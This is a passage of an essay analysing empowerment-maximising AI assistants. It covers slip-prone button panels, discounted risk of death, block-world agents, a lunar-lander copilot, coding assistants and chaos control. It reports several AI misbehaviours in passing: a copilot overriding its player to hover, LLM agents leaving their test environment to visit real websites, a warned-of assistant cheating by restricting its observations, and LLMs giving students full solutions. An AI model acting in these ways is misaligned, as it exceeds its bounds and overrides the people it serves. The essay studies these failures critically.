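Boudaoud, Spjut and Kim (2022) tested the effect of gain directly in *Mouse Sensitivity Effects in First-Person Targeting Tasks*. Experienced video game players turned their view onto a stationary target and clicked, at six mouse sensitivities, the highest 32 times the lowest. The 13 players whose data they analysed were fastest, and had the highest throughput, in a middle range. In theory, sensitivity should not change the difficulty of the task, because raising it shrinks the distance the hand must move and the margin for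 error in the same proportion. Boudaoud and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to a trade-off between speed and precision. With the lever, control also falls at high gain when a person's aims stay the same size. The capacity formula does not predict this fall, since its curve only flattens as gain increases.

Enlarging a target on the screen doesn't help much if the hand still has to be as exact as before. *Intermittent control as a model of mouse movements* (2021) describes a 2004 experiment with "semantic pointing", in which each target's size on the screen was independent of its size in mouse movement. Performance seemed to depend on the size in mouse movement, as one would expect if the hand is the bottleneck.

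An assistant would have to measure each person with each device, and again when the person is having a bad day, because these measurements don't give one number that works for everybody. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports throughputs of 4.78 to 6.37 bits per second for a mouse, but only 0.32 to 0.47 for a brain-computer interface in the same tasks. Amplifying the interface's output can't recover what it failed to pick up.

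*Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) argues that Fitts's method underestimates what the motor system can convey, because it covers only aimed movements of one or a few body parts towards targets that the experimenter has chosen. The paper proposes counting only the part of a movement that a person can reproduce accurately, so a flourish that a dancer can repeat would count but a stumble wouldn't. This is a sensible way to separate intention from noise without access to a person's thoughts, and it would suit an assistant too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister, which it describes as contested, that the total output of human behaviour is about 10 bits per second. Whatever the right figure is, it is finite, so a model that assumes people have unlimited precision is wrong.

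### The wrong button

Many slips are all-or-nothing. A person presses the wrong button or picks up the wrong bottle. Take another invented example, a panel with k buttons, each of which has its own outcome. The person's finger lands on the intended button most of the time, but with probability e it slips and is equally likely to land on any of the others. The capacity from intention to outcome is

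C = log₂ k − H(e) − e log₂(k − 1)

The first term is the empowerment of someone who never slips. The second, H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), is the observer's uncertainty about whether a slip has happened. The last is the uncertainty, if a slip has happened, about which other button the person meant.

A panel with 1,024 buttons and a slip rate of 10 per cent scores 10 − 0.47 − 1.00 = 8.53 bits. A panel with 4 buttons and a slip rate of 1 per cent scores 2 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 1.90 bits. The large panel scores four and a half times as high, even though the person slips ten times as often. At the 19.2 per cent miss rate that Dunlop and MacKenzie measured under strong tremor, it would still score 7.37 bits. The person would have to slip on about 72 per cent of presses on the large panel before the small one scored higher. Each doubling of the number of buttons adds nearly a whole bit, because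 slips remove only a fraction of it equal to the slip rate.

This is the right verdict for a telephone engineer. Capacity is the rate at which a sender can get messages through reliably by spreading each one over many uses of the link, with enough repetition for the receiver to detect and correct errors. A link that garbles a tenth of its symbols is still good if it has 1,024 symbols to choose from, because nobody acts on a symbol until the receiver has decoded the whole message. But when a person presses buttons on a panel, every press takes effect at once, including the wrong ones, and pressing the right button five more times doesn't undo what the wrong one did.

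The formula also doesn't account for the consequences of a slip. Its only inputs are the number of outcomes and the slip rate, so it gives 8.53 bits whether the other 1,023 buttons change the colour of the lights or set fire to the house.

It gets worse if slips have their own outcome. Suppose that every slip on the large panel electrocutes the person, and that no button does so deliberately. The capacity rises from 8.53 bits to 9.0. When a slip turned the lights green, an observer might have thought that the person wanted green lights, but an electrocution can only mean a slip, so the observer no longer mistakes slips for choices. If a slip killed the person in a different, recognisable way for each intended button, the outcome would always reveal which button the person had meant to press, and the capacity would be the full 10 bits, as if nobody ever slipped. Mutual information is higher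 when outcomes are easier to tell apart, as disasters often are.

The danger of a slip depends on what share of the outcomes are bad, and a large number of outcomes is not dangerous in itself. If one of the 1,024 buttons is lethal, a person who never means to press it will hit it by accident about once in 10,000 presses. With one lethal button out of four, this happens once in 300 presses, even though slips are much rarer. A thousand harmless options are good to have, but an assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to keep them harmless, except where a bad outcome would reduce the person's later empowerment.

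### The reply from future empowerment

That exception is the main reply to the worry, and a serious one. Salge and colleagues argue that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid dying, because the dead have no empowerment. An assistant that cares about a person's later empowerment should count a fatal slip as the loss of all the empowerment that person would have had afterwards. The size of that loss depends on how far ahead the assistant looks.

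An assistant that chose its actions the way the pendulum controllers did would consider only the person's expected empowerment in the next state. Suppose it could move a person from the small panel (1.90 bits) to the large one (8.53 bits), at some risk of killing them on the way. It would do so if the chance of survival times 8.53 exceeded 1.90, which means it would accept any risk of death below 78 per cent.

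A more patient assistant adds up the person's empowerment over all future steps, and multiplies by a discount factor γ, slightly less than one, for each step of delay. Salge and colleagues point out that their one-step method doesn't necessarily maximise any such total, so what follows goes beyond their proposal. Let each step at the large panel carry a risk q of death, and let the small panel carry none. The totals are

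small panel: C_low / (1 − γ)

large panel: C_high / (1 − γ(1 − q))

and the large panel wins as long as

q < (1 − γ)(C_high/C_low − 1) / γ

With the two scores of 8.53 and 1.90 bits, and γ = 0.99, the assistant will choose the large panel whenever the risk of death is below 3.5 per cent a step. Just under that limit, half the people it helped would be dead within 20 steps. With γ = 0.999, the limit drops to 0.35 per cent a step, and half would die within about 200 steps.

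A tenfold increase in patience makes the assistant about ten times as careful at each step. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives it a planning horizon of roughly 100 steps, and at the break-even risk a person survives 28 steps on average. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 steps and the person survives 287. In both cases, though, the assistant will accept the person surviving for less than a third of its horizon on average, because the large panel offers four and a half times as many bits per step while the person is alive.

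The permitted risk falls to zero as γ approaches one only if people are otherwise immortal. If a person already faces some ordinary risk of death at every step, total empowerment without discounting is finite and equals the empowerment per step divided by the risk per step. An assistant that doesn't discount would then choose the large panel unless the panel raised the total risk to about 4.5 times the ordinary level. For someone with a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in a given year, the assistant would accept a total risk of almost 0.9 per cent.

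The logarithm in the definition greatly reduces these figures. If the assistant counted distinguishable outcomes instead of bits, the large panel would score about 99 times as much as the small one rather than 4.5 times, and the break-even risk at γ = 0.99 would be about 99 per cent a step.

It also helps if the assistant knows about the tremor. On the lever, turning the gain up from 10 to 100 is worth a risk of at most 0.17 per cent a step at γ = 0.99. If the assistant believes the person's hand is perfectly steady, the same change seems worth a risk of 1 per cent. That assistant would probably misjudge the risk itself too. In a model where hands never slip, nobody pushes the load through the glass by accident, so the assistant would put the danger from slips at zero and see no reason to be patient.

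Death is also the harm that the reply handles best. Empowerment falls when an accident leaves somebody injured, locked up or penniless, so an assistant that looks ahead has a reason to prevent such accidents. Other losses don't reduce the number of options. A slip might delete the only copy of a novel, send a private letter to everyone the writer knows, or kill somebody else. If the person can still bring about as many distinguishable outcomes as before, the assistant counts no loss, however far ahead it looks.

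## A block world, a lunar lander and a coding assistant: what empowerment-driven agents have done

An assistant that maximises empowerment will install a lethal door or a violent lever only if it can change the world that much and its method of estimating empowerment gives the result a higher score. Researchers have built several programs that pursue empowerment by changing their own situation or a person's. One rebuilt its surroundings, another shared the controls of a simulated spacecraft with a person, and a more recent one completes programmers' lines of code.

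### Stairs, tunnels and islands

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani placed a simulated agent in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. On each turn the agent can step in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing, which makes twelve actions. To choose the next action, the program looks at the result of each one the agent could take. From each result, it tries 1,000 random fifteen-turn sequences, out of about 15 quadrillion, and counts the different places where the agent ends up. It then picks the action with the highest count. The world contains no noise, and the program has an exact model of it.

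What the agent built depended on its body. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and stacked the earth into staircases, which let it move quickly between levels. A flying agent dug out the middle of its world and destroyed the blocks, which were only in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have climbed out of a hole. Its score still included the bottoms of holes it would never dig. The researchers mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which an agent can get back to where it started. An assistant using that variant would get no credit for giving someone a door onto an empty lift shaft, because a person who stepped through couldn't get back.

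Salge, Glackin and Polani then added lava, which kills an agent that comes next to it. When a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of its world, it fetched a block, bridged the stream and crossed, although the program searched only one action ahead for a better situation. In a harder version, the lava spread across the ground every five turns. Nobody had programmed a penalty for dying, but no agent died in about 50 trials. Most often the agent put down a block, stepped onto it and let the lava flow around it. Some agents dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench.

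The staircases are robust, since an agent that takes a wrong step can step back. The islands are fragile, and on an island of one block a step in any direction is fatal. The caves are safer, but removing the wrong block from the ceiling lets the lava in. The agents survived because they never made slips. If one turn in a hundred had produced an accidental step, an agent on a one-block island would have had about a 7 per cent chance of lasting from turn 40, when one agent finished its island, to turn 300. The caves also eventually gave more room to move. But an agent's empowerment dropped sharply when it first went underground, which probably made a program that looked only one action ahead less likely to choose that move.

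The agents made more places reachable but did not make the world react more strongly to each action. They had little incentive to, because the program counted only where the agent stood. The world in which the three bodies competed has 72 cells, which limits empowerment to 6.2 bits, while a sequence of 15 actions could in principle carry 53.8 bits. Most sequences therefore have to end in the same cell as other sequences.

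Random sampling adds a preference for places with many routes to them. If one sequence in a hundred leads to a place, 1,000 tries will almost certainly find it, but if only one in 10,000 does, they will find it less than a tenth of the time. Salge, Glackin and Polani saw this as an unplanned benefit, since an agent is less likely to lose access to a place it can reach in several ways. The benefit depends on destinations being scarce, though. If the program had counted every arrangement of blocks as a separate outcome, a world in which each sequence ended differently would have produced 1,000 outcomes from 1,000 tries, the highest possible score.

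### Scatter mistaken for control

*AvE*, by Yuqing Du and colleagues, tested empowerment with real users in 2020, in a program that helped people land a simulated spacecraft. Estimating empowerment properly would have been too slow for a program that had to learn while somebody played, so the researchers used a spread proxy, which estimates empowerment from how widely final states scatter when actions are random. From the current state, the program simulates ten flights with random control inputs and calculates the variance of their end points. It treats a larger variance as a sign that the pilot has more control.

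Outcomes can be widely scattered even when a person has no control over them. Suppose a trolley on a track has two buttons, one that moves it one metre to the left and one that moves it one metre to the right. Random presses give a variance of 1, and the person has 1 bit of empowerment. A broken trolley rolls ten metres left or right on the toss of a coin, whichever button the person presses. Its variance is 100 and its empowerment is zero, so the spread proxy is a hundred times as high for the broken trolley as for the working one.

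Even without randomness, the proxy can be higher for a few outcomes that are far apart than for many that are closer together. A trolley with 21 buttons, one for each whole-metre position from ten metres left to ten metres right, gives the person 4.39 bits of empowerment and a variance of about 37. If the person can send it only to the two ends, the variance rises to 100 but the empowerment falls to 1 bit.

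The proxy also keeps rising when further amplification adds little empowerment. On the lever with the unsteady hand, raising the gain from 10 to 100 added only 0.49 bits of empowerment but multiplied the variance of the load's position by 99. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise of the same size in every state and a signal much larger than the noise. Amplified tremor and the broken trolley both violate the equal-noise assumption.

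### The copilot that would not land

A copilot trained on this proxy might have flung the spacecraft about. It made it steadier.

The game was Lunar Lander, in which a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Most people find it very hard. The copilot had access to the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It replaced the player's input only when it estimated that input to be much worse than the best available one. Its reward came from successful landings and from the spread proxy, which was multiplied by 0.001.

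Twenty people practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each of two copilots, one trained with the proxy and one without. The order varied between players, who didn't know how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with the proxy copilot and 17 per cent with the other. On a seven-point scale, they also agreed more strongly that the proxy copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They felt more in control with it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

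Du and colleagues had first tested the copilots with simulated pilots. The one most like a person who makes slips took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time. Alone, it landed in 11.6 per cent of games, compared with 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the proxy copilot. Another pilot, which kept repeating its previous action, gained nothing from the proxy copilot.

The players' comments suggested that the proxy copilot slowed the lander and kept it stable, but gave them somewhat less control of the side thrusters. The copilot couldn't strengthen the thrusters or change the physics, so it could increase the scatter only by choosing where and how the lander flew. Random thrusts scatter a lander about equally at any speed until it hits something, and a slow, level lander high above the ground takes the longest to hit anything. This is probably why the proxy rewarded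 slow, stable flying, though Du and colleagues left a rigorous study of the proxy to later work.

When the researchers gave the proxy too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered to keep options open, since a lander on the ground can go almost nowhere. This happened partly because the game is short. A real lander that kept hovering would run out of fuel and crash, while a crew that landed safely might have years of work to do. An assistant that looked further ahead would have a reason to land.

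A longer horizon doesn't help people who want to give up options permanently. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that tries to prevent that choice. As with the hovering copilot, the person's own decisions would have too little effect, which is nearly the opposite of a hypersensitive world.

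### Predicting the future with and without the person

Myers and colleagues replaced the spread proxy with effective empowerment, a measure that handles the broken trolley correctly. It is the mutual information between a person's current action and the state of the world a random number of steps later, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. Unlike channel capacity, it depends on the person's own habits.

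Neural networks do the estimating. One network receives the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action, and learns to pick out the later state that really followed from among decoys. A second network does the same without seeing the person's action. After training, each network's score approximates the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is, given what the network has seen, than it is in general. Subtracting one score from the other leaves, apart from a constant,

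log [ P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state | state, assistant's action) ]

The average of this quantity is the information that the person's action carries about the future, and the assistant learns by trial and error to make it large. Suppose someone presses the two buttons on the working trolley equally often. Knowing which button they pressed doubles the probability of the trolley's stopping place from a half to one, which gives a score of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. On the broken trolley the probability stays at a half, so the ratio is one and the score is zero. The distance the trolley rolls doesn't affect the score.

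Myers and colleagues tried the method in a grid world that Du and colleagues had devised, where a simulated person walks towards a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of the way. In Du and colleagues' original test, the person was boxed in at the centre. An assistant that tried to infer the goal always succeeded when it had only two candidates, one of them correct, but succeeded only half the time when it had to consider every cell. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the goal-inferring assistant had only two candidates.

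That test used few blocks. Myers and colleagues went up to ten, and on the harder versions the spread proxy did worse than an assistant that acted at random, while effective empowerment did much better than the proxy. They then moved to Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant carries ingredients and dishes for a program that imitates human players. The average rewards were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Spread proxy | Random assistant |
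|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the person had put an onion in a pot and then add another onion to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. The assistant amplified the person's action in a small way, since the person's choice of pot now decided where two onions went instead of one. This is helpful if the person meant to use that pot, but if they had dropped the onion into the wrong pot by accident, an assistant that followed in the same way would have doubled the mistake.

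Effective empowerment doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it is calculated from the action the person takes, whether or not they intended it. Suppose somebody wants only to hold the lever still, so every movement of the lever is tremor. If the assistant treats the hand's movement as the action, increasing the gain from 1 to 100 raises this person's effective empowerment from 0.007 bits to 3.33 bits, entirely through movements they were trying not to make.

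Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees people at least a certain average reward, but their assumptions are not very realistic. They assume that people tend to choose actions according to the actions' actual value to them, which requires knowing roughly what the actions do. They also assume that people's goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. Under this second assumption, setting fire to the kitchen is as likely a goal as cooking dinner, and an assistant that makes both equally easy counts as helpful.

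The method also requires the assistant to see what the person does and to learn by trial and error, which is a poor way to find out how a person copes with a more sensitive world. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people, and they warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might find ways to cheat. They also point out that somebody has to decide whom to empower, which matters whenever helping one person harms another. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* likewise relies on a model of how people actually behave, but makes that behaviour depend on their goals.

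### Knowing when to stop typing

The most practical use of the idea so far is in coding assistants built on large language models (LLMs). Such an assistant often suggests a long block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to fix where the code rests on a wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to finish what the programmer was obviously going to write and then stop.

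The training examples come from completed programs. An LLM estimates the probability of each piece of a program given the code before it. The example ends just before the running product of these probabilities falls below a threshold. If four consecutive pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, the example includes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

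This rule is connected to empowerment because a piece of text can't carry more information about the finished program than there was uncertainty about the piece itself. Predictable text therefore has low empowerment, and programmers lose little by leaving it to a machine. But unpredictable text isn't always important. It may be hard to guess whether a programmer will call a variable "k" or "count", though the program works the same way with either. The assistant still stops before the variable name, as it would before a choice of algorithm.

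Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competition problems, with another LLM playing the programmer. An assistant built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with the strongest alternative. They then asked 18 people to work on Python problems for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the new one and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the new one more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and they later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the new one.

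People may simply have liked being interrupted less. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and they were about half as long. The threshold for what counted as obvious was also loose in this part of the study, since a training example could continue until its probability had fallen to about 6 per cent. Both experiments used competition problems, which differ a good deal from ordinary code.

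In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) looked more directly at whether a high score marks an important moment. Using a method similar to that of Myers and colleagues, they estimated the effective empowerment of LLM agents, rather than of users, from records of the agents at work. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping site before it could use the administrator's panel. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (Mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate is approximate.) Scores differed clearly between valid and invalid passwords but not between valid and invalid usernames, perhaps because a correct username is useless without the password.

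In a customer-service test, however, the agents completed only 3 to 7 per cent of their tasks. The smaller models scored higher on empowerment than the larger ones because they invented many different invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. Their actions were closely linked to the outcomes, but the outcomes were useless. Mistakes with distinctive results count as influence, as they did on the panel where each mistake caused a recognisably different death. In another test, one model's score was inflated because it visited real websites outside the test environment in 40 per cent of its attempts. Song and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects what an agent does to its environment, not whether it completes the task.

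The coding assistant lets each of a programmer's keystrokes determine more of the resulting program. Suppose a programmer has to type 40 predictable characters and then press one of eight keys, each of which leads to a different program. By hand, this 3-bit choice takes 41 keystrokes. With the assistant, it takes two, one to accept the suggestion and one to choose, so each keystroke determines about twenty times as many bits on average.

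This increase in sensitivity is mild and useful. The programmer still chooses among the same eight programs, can read the suggestion before accepting it, and can delete it afterwards. Someone who mistypes one keystroke in a hundred would make at least one mistake in about 34 per cent of such stretches when typing by hand, and in about 2 per cent with the assistant. The chance of choosing the wrong program stays at 1 per cent, because the assistant removes only the keystrokes where a slip would have been a harmless typo.

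Without training of this kind, LLMs tend to leave people too little to decide. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared LLMs with human helpers when both could watch a student's reasoning and step in. The LLMs stepped in more often and much earlier. They gave the full solution in 14.2 per cent of cases, about twice as often as the humans, and a nearly complete outline of it in about 48 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the humans. A student who has been given the solution has little influence left over how the problem turns out, and an assistant that stopped at each decision and left it to the student would be an improvement.

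Ellis and colleagues expect their method to extend to assistants that infer when somebody would predictably do something and do it for them. Unlike in a text editor, the person might not see the action beforehand or be able to undo it. An assistant that acts whenever it is at least 80 per cent sure could be wrong up to one time in five. A wrong guess in a text editor takes the programmer only a moment to read, but an email or a payment may be impossible to take back.

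## A spacecraft that can be steered and weather that cannot: sensitivity with and without knowledge

Sensitivity is most useful to people who know how to exploit it. In a chaotic system, nearly identical states move apart exponentially (the system has a positive Lyapunov exponent), so a very small push can produce any of many large effects. Engineers have used this to control lasers and chemical reactions, and to send a spacecraft to a comet, with only small adjustments. If an assistant could give people this kind of control, a highly sensitive world might be good to live in.

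### Holding chaos in place

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006) describes a method that Ott published with Celso Grebogi and James Yorke in 1990. A chaotic system never settles down, but it contains infinitely many cycles that it would repeat forever if it started exactly on one of them. Each cycle is unstable, like the upright pendulum. The controller chooses a cycle, waits until the system comes close to it, and pushes the system slightly towards it. The push is never exactly right, so the system starts to drift away and the controller pushes again. Less noise and smaller measurement errors allow smaller pushes.

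A textbook model of an animal population shows the arithmetic. Each year's population x, as a fraction of the largest possible one, follows from the previous year's:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

With r = 4, the population fluctuates chaotically between 0 and 1. It would stay at 0.75 for ever if it ever hit that value exactly, but any small deviation from 0.75 doubles every year. Suppose a controller can change r by up to 0.1, perhaps by adjusting the food supply. Near 0.75, a change of δr shifts next year's population by 0.1875 × δr, so cancelling a deviation of δx takes

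δr = 2δx / 0.1875, or about 10.7 × δx

If the population is 0.755, the controller raises r to 4.053, and next year's population is 0.7498 instead of 0.7399. Without further corrections, the remaining error would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

The controller can cancel only deviations of up to about 0.009, and the population comes that close to 0.75 about once every 73 years. A controller limited to a tenth of the force would wait about ten times as long. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) confirms that experimenters often found the method slow, but it worked on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, a laser, an electronic circuit, a convecting fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

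A small push can switch a chaotic system to entirely different behaviour, whereas a push of the same size only slightly shifts a stable cycle. The population model has 99 cycles that repeat every ten years and 52,377 that repeat every twenty, so the choice of a cycle carries 6.6 bits in the first case and 15.7 in the second. Most of these extra bits have little practical value. Ott reports that his 1996 work with Brian Hunt found that the best performance, or something close to it, usually occurs on a short cycle. Somebody running a chemical reactor for its output would therefore gain little from tens of thousands of longer cycles.

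Ott's article also gives an example in which the bits are exactly what the user wants. A chaotic oscillator produces an irregular series of positive and negative peaks. Hayes and colleagues showed in 1993 that small adjustments could make the peaks spell a binary message, so that a weak control signal determined a strong transmitted one. Such an amplifier gives its user real influence because the user knows which adjustment produces which peak.

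### The flight to Giacobini–Zinner

NASA launched the probe ISEE-3 in 1978 to observe the solar wind from a point between the Earth and the Sun. When it had finished its main mission, a team led by Robert Farquhar looked for a way to send it to the comet Giacobini–Zinner, which was due in 1985. The probe had 75 per cent of its original 91 kg of fuel left, according to Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015). Redirecting it was much cheaper than launching another spacecraft, but the team had to find a route that the remaining fuel would cover.

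Controllers fired the thrusters on 10 June 1982 to leave the observing post. LePage's *The ICE mission* recounts that the route to the comet took 18 months of long loops around the Earth and the Moon, with 37 thruster firings and five flybys of the Moon. Close to the Moon, a small change in a spacecraft's path on the way in makes a large change in its direction on the way out, so the Moon's gravity provided most of the change in course. The last flyby, on 22 December 1983, took the probe within 120 km of the surface and through the Moon's shadow. Its battery was dead, so it would be without power for 28 minutes, and the controllers feared that the fuel would freeze and burst the pipes. The probe survived, left the Earth–Moon system, and on 11 September 1985 became the first spacecraft to visit a comet, passing it at a distance that Space College gives as 7,862 km.

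Ott says the project succeeded only because the probe's free motion was chaotic. The same sensitivity would have magnified any mistake. The comet was about 70 million km from Earth, and an error of a hundredth of a degree over that distance is roughly 12,000 km. A small error before the last flyby could also have sent the probe into the Moon.

The controllers could use the sensitivity because they had an accurate model of gravity, could measure where the probe was, could keep correcting its course, and had chosen a target. The model doesn't always have to be complete. *Uniformly hyperbolic control theory* (2015) notes that the 1990 method needs only local information about the system near the chosen cycle, and Ott explains that researchers can get this from recordings of the system running freely. But a controller still has to measure the state and keep correcting it.

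Suppose NASA had given control of the thrusters to somebody who knew nothing about orbits. As in the corridor with the swapped door signs, this person would have had as much empowerment as Farquhar's team, but would almost certainly have missed the comet. An assistant could solve the problem by showing the person a list of destinations and calculating the thruster firings itself. The person would have fewer options than the full set of trajectories, but would be able to use them.

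### Weather that nobody chose

The atmosphere is chaotic too. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who built a three-equation model of chaos in 1963, is usually credited with discovering the butterfly effect. Palmer (2024) gives the standard version, in which a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas a week later. Since nobody can observe all the butterflies in Brazil, nobody can reliably forecast tornadoes in Texas a week ahead.

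In the three-equation model, small errors double at a fairly steady average rate, so measuring the starting state twice as accurately always adds about the same amount of time to a forecast. In 1969, Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere may be harder to predict, because small eddies change faster than large ones and errors in them grow faster. In a standard model of turbulence, an eddy half the size turns over in 63 per cent of the time. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest eddy they can measure, they gain only 63 per cent as much extra time as they did from the previous halving. The total can't exceed

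1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 2.7

times the turnover time of the largest eddies, however good the instruments are. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, put the practical limit at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than a guess from historical averages. They argue that no intelligence, however great, could remove limits of this kind, because measurements are never perfectly precise.

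It is less certain that a single gesture affects distant weather at all. Science News Explores' *What is chaos theory?* reports that the mathematician Bo-Wen Shen doubts the butterfly story and thinks people have wrongly extended it to small human actions. If the disturbance from a gesture dies away, the gesture adds nothing to anyone's empowerment over the weather. The rest of this argument assumes that the disturbance grows.

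Some researchers hope to steer the weather anyway. John von Neumann hoped to do so around 1950, and *The Control of Dynamical Systems* quotes his slogan, "All unstable processes, we shall control." A comment on the forum post *You can't predict a game of pinball* suggests stopping a hurricane long before it forms by disrupting the warm air it would have grown from. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* describes how two scientists in Japan used simulations of a simple chaotic model to show how small changes might prevent extreme weather. *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (Miyoshi, 2026) explores a theoretical framework for control beyond the limit of prediction.

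A system can be controlled for longer than it can be predicted. Nobody can predict where a free upright pendulum will be in an hour, but a controller can keep it upright for an hour because it only has to predict as far as the next correction. Weather control would also require repeated corrections. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) says that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grow.

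The knowledge needed to steer weather is improving. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used an AI forecasting model to find the small initial changes that most affect a cyclone's track, and a conventional model produced a similar pattern of growth. The immediate purpose is to show forecasters where extra measurements would help. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), which calls its approach "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", acknowledges that computing the best time, place and size for a push in a full model of the atmosphere is not yet practical. Governments with satellites and fleets of aircraft may one day be able to divert a storm. Somebody waving to a neighbour isn't trying to affect a storm, and has no atmospheric model, measurements or chance to correct the result.

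Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, James Lenman (2000) imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that most of the consequences of our actions are hidden from us forever, which is awkward for any theory that judges actions by all their consequences. Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, replied that the simple cases are less troubling than they look. If a person has no more reason to think that a wave of the hand will cause a distant disaster than that it will prevent one, the two possibilities cancel out in expectation and the person can ignore them. She thought the serious cases were those in which people have substantial reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them.

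This cancelling doesn't happen in the calculation of empowerment. A storm that a wave might start and a storm that it might prevent are two different outcomes, and each adds to the total. The data-processing inequality from the lever example shows what the total leaves out. Let T be the weather a person would like in three weeks' time, A the gesture they make today and S the weather that follows. A person who doesn't know which gesture leads to which weather will gesture in the same way whatever weather they want, so the gesture carries no information about T and

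I(T; S) ≤ I(T; A) = 0

The gesture may have a decisive effect on the weather, but the person's wishes have none.

### How many bits are in a wave of the hand

An invented example shows how much depends on the model. Suppose a person can make any of 1,024 gestures, from a slight wave to a broad one. The difference between the effects of two neighbouring gestures starts at about a millionth of the smallest difference an observer could detect, and doubles every day.

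| What the model includes | Horizon | Empowerment from one gesture (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, air described in detail | 10 days | 0 |
| No noise, air described in detail | 15 days | 5 |
| No noise, air described in detail | 20 days or more | 10 |
| No noise, only whether it rains in Paris on one day | 30 days | 1 |
| No noise, only Europe's average rainfall over the next ten years | ten years | about 0 |
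| Random air movements with a million times the variance of the gesture's effect | any | less than 0.000001 |

Describing the air twice as finely has the same effect as waiting another day. In a noise-free model with a long enough horizon and a fine enough description, everyone's empowerment reaches the maximum set by the number of different things they can do. A person who made one of these gestures every second for a day would have 864,000 bits of empowerment a few weeks later, compared with 5.93 bits for Klyubin and colleagues' agent on the empty grid.

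An assistant that used such a model would have no reason to make the world more sensitive, but it would also have little reason to do anything else. For example, a prisoner who could wave would score as highly as a free person who could only wave, so the assistant would not unlock the cell.

Realistic noise removes nearly all of this empowerment. Passing cars, leaves and warm pavements already move the air around the person, and the atmosphere amplifies these movements along with the gesture, as the lever amplified tremor. If the random movements have a million times the variance of the gesture's effect, the formula for the lever's ceiling gives ½ log₂(1 + 1/1,000,000), or about 0.0000007 bits, and a longer horizon doesn't raise it.

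Describing the outcome more coarsely is a less reliable remedy. If the only outcomes are rain or no rain in Paris, the person can have at most 1 bit of empowerment. But in a noise-free model they would have almost exactly that, because some of the 1,024 gestures would almost certainly lead to rain and others wouldn't. The description has to leave out specifically what chaos makes unpredictable, as a ten-year average largely does.

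This problem had already come up in work on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires. One version, described in the Arbital article *Low impact*, measures the distance between what happens when the system acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing. In a detailed enough model of physics, that distance includes how far atoms have moved. Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* (2019) adapts two examples from Arbital to test such measures.

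In Filan's "Chaotic Weather", a system has to cool a data centre. Almost anything it does will eventually move nearly every air molecule on Earth. A measure based on molecules therefore scores ordinary cooling as no better than starting an ice age, which would cool the data centre more efficiently. Filan wants the system to choose ordinary cooling, and suggests that the measure could ignore the momentum of individual molecules and look at averages over regions.

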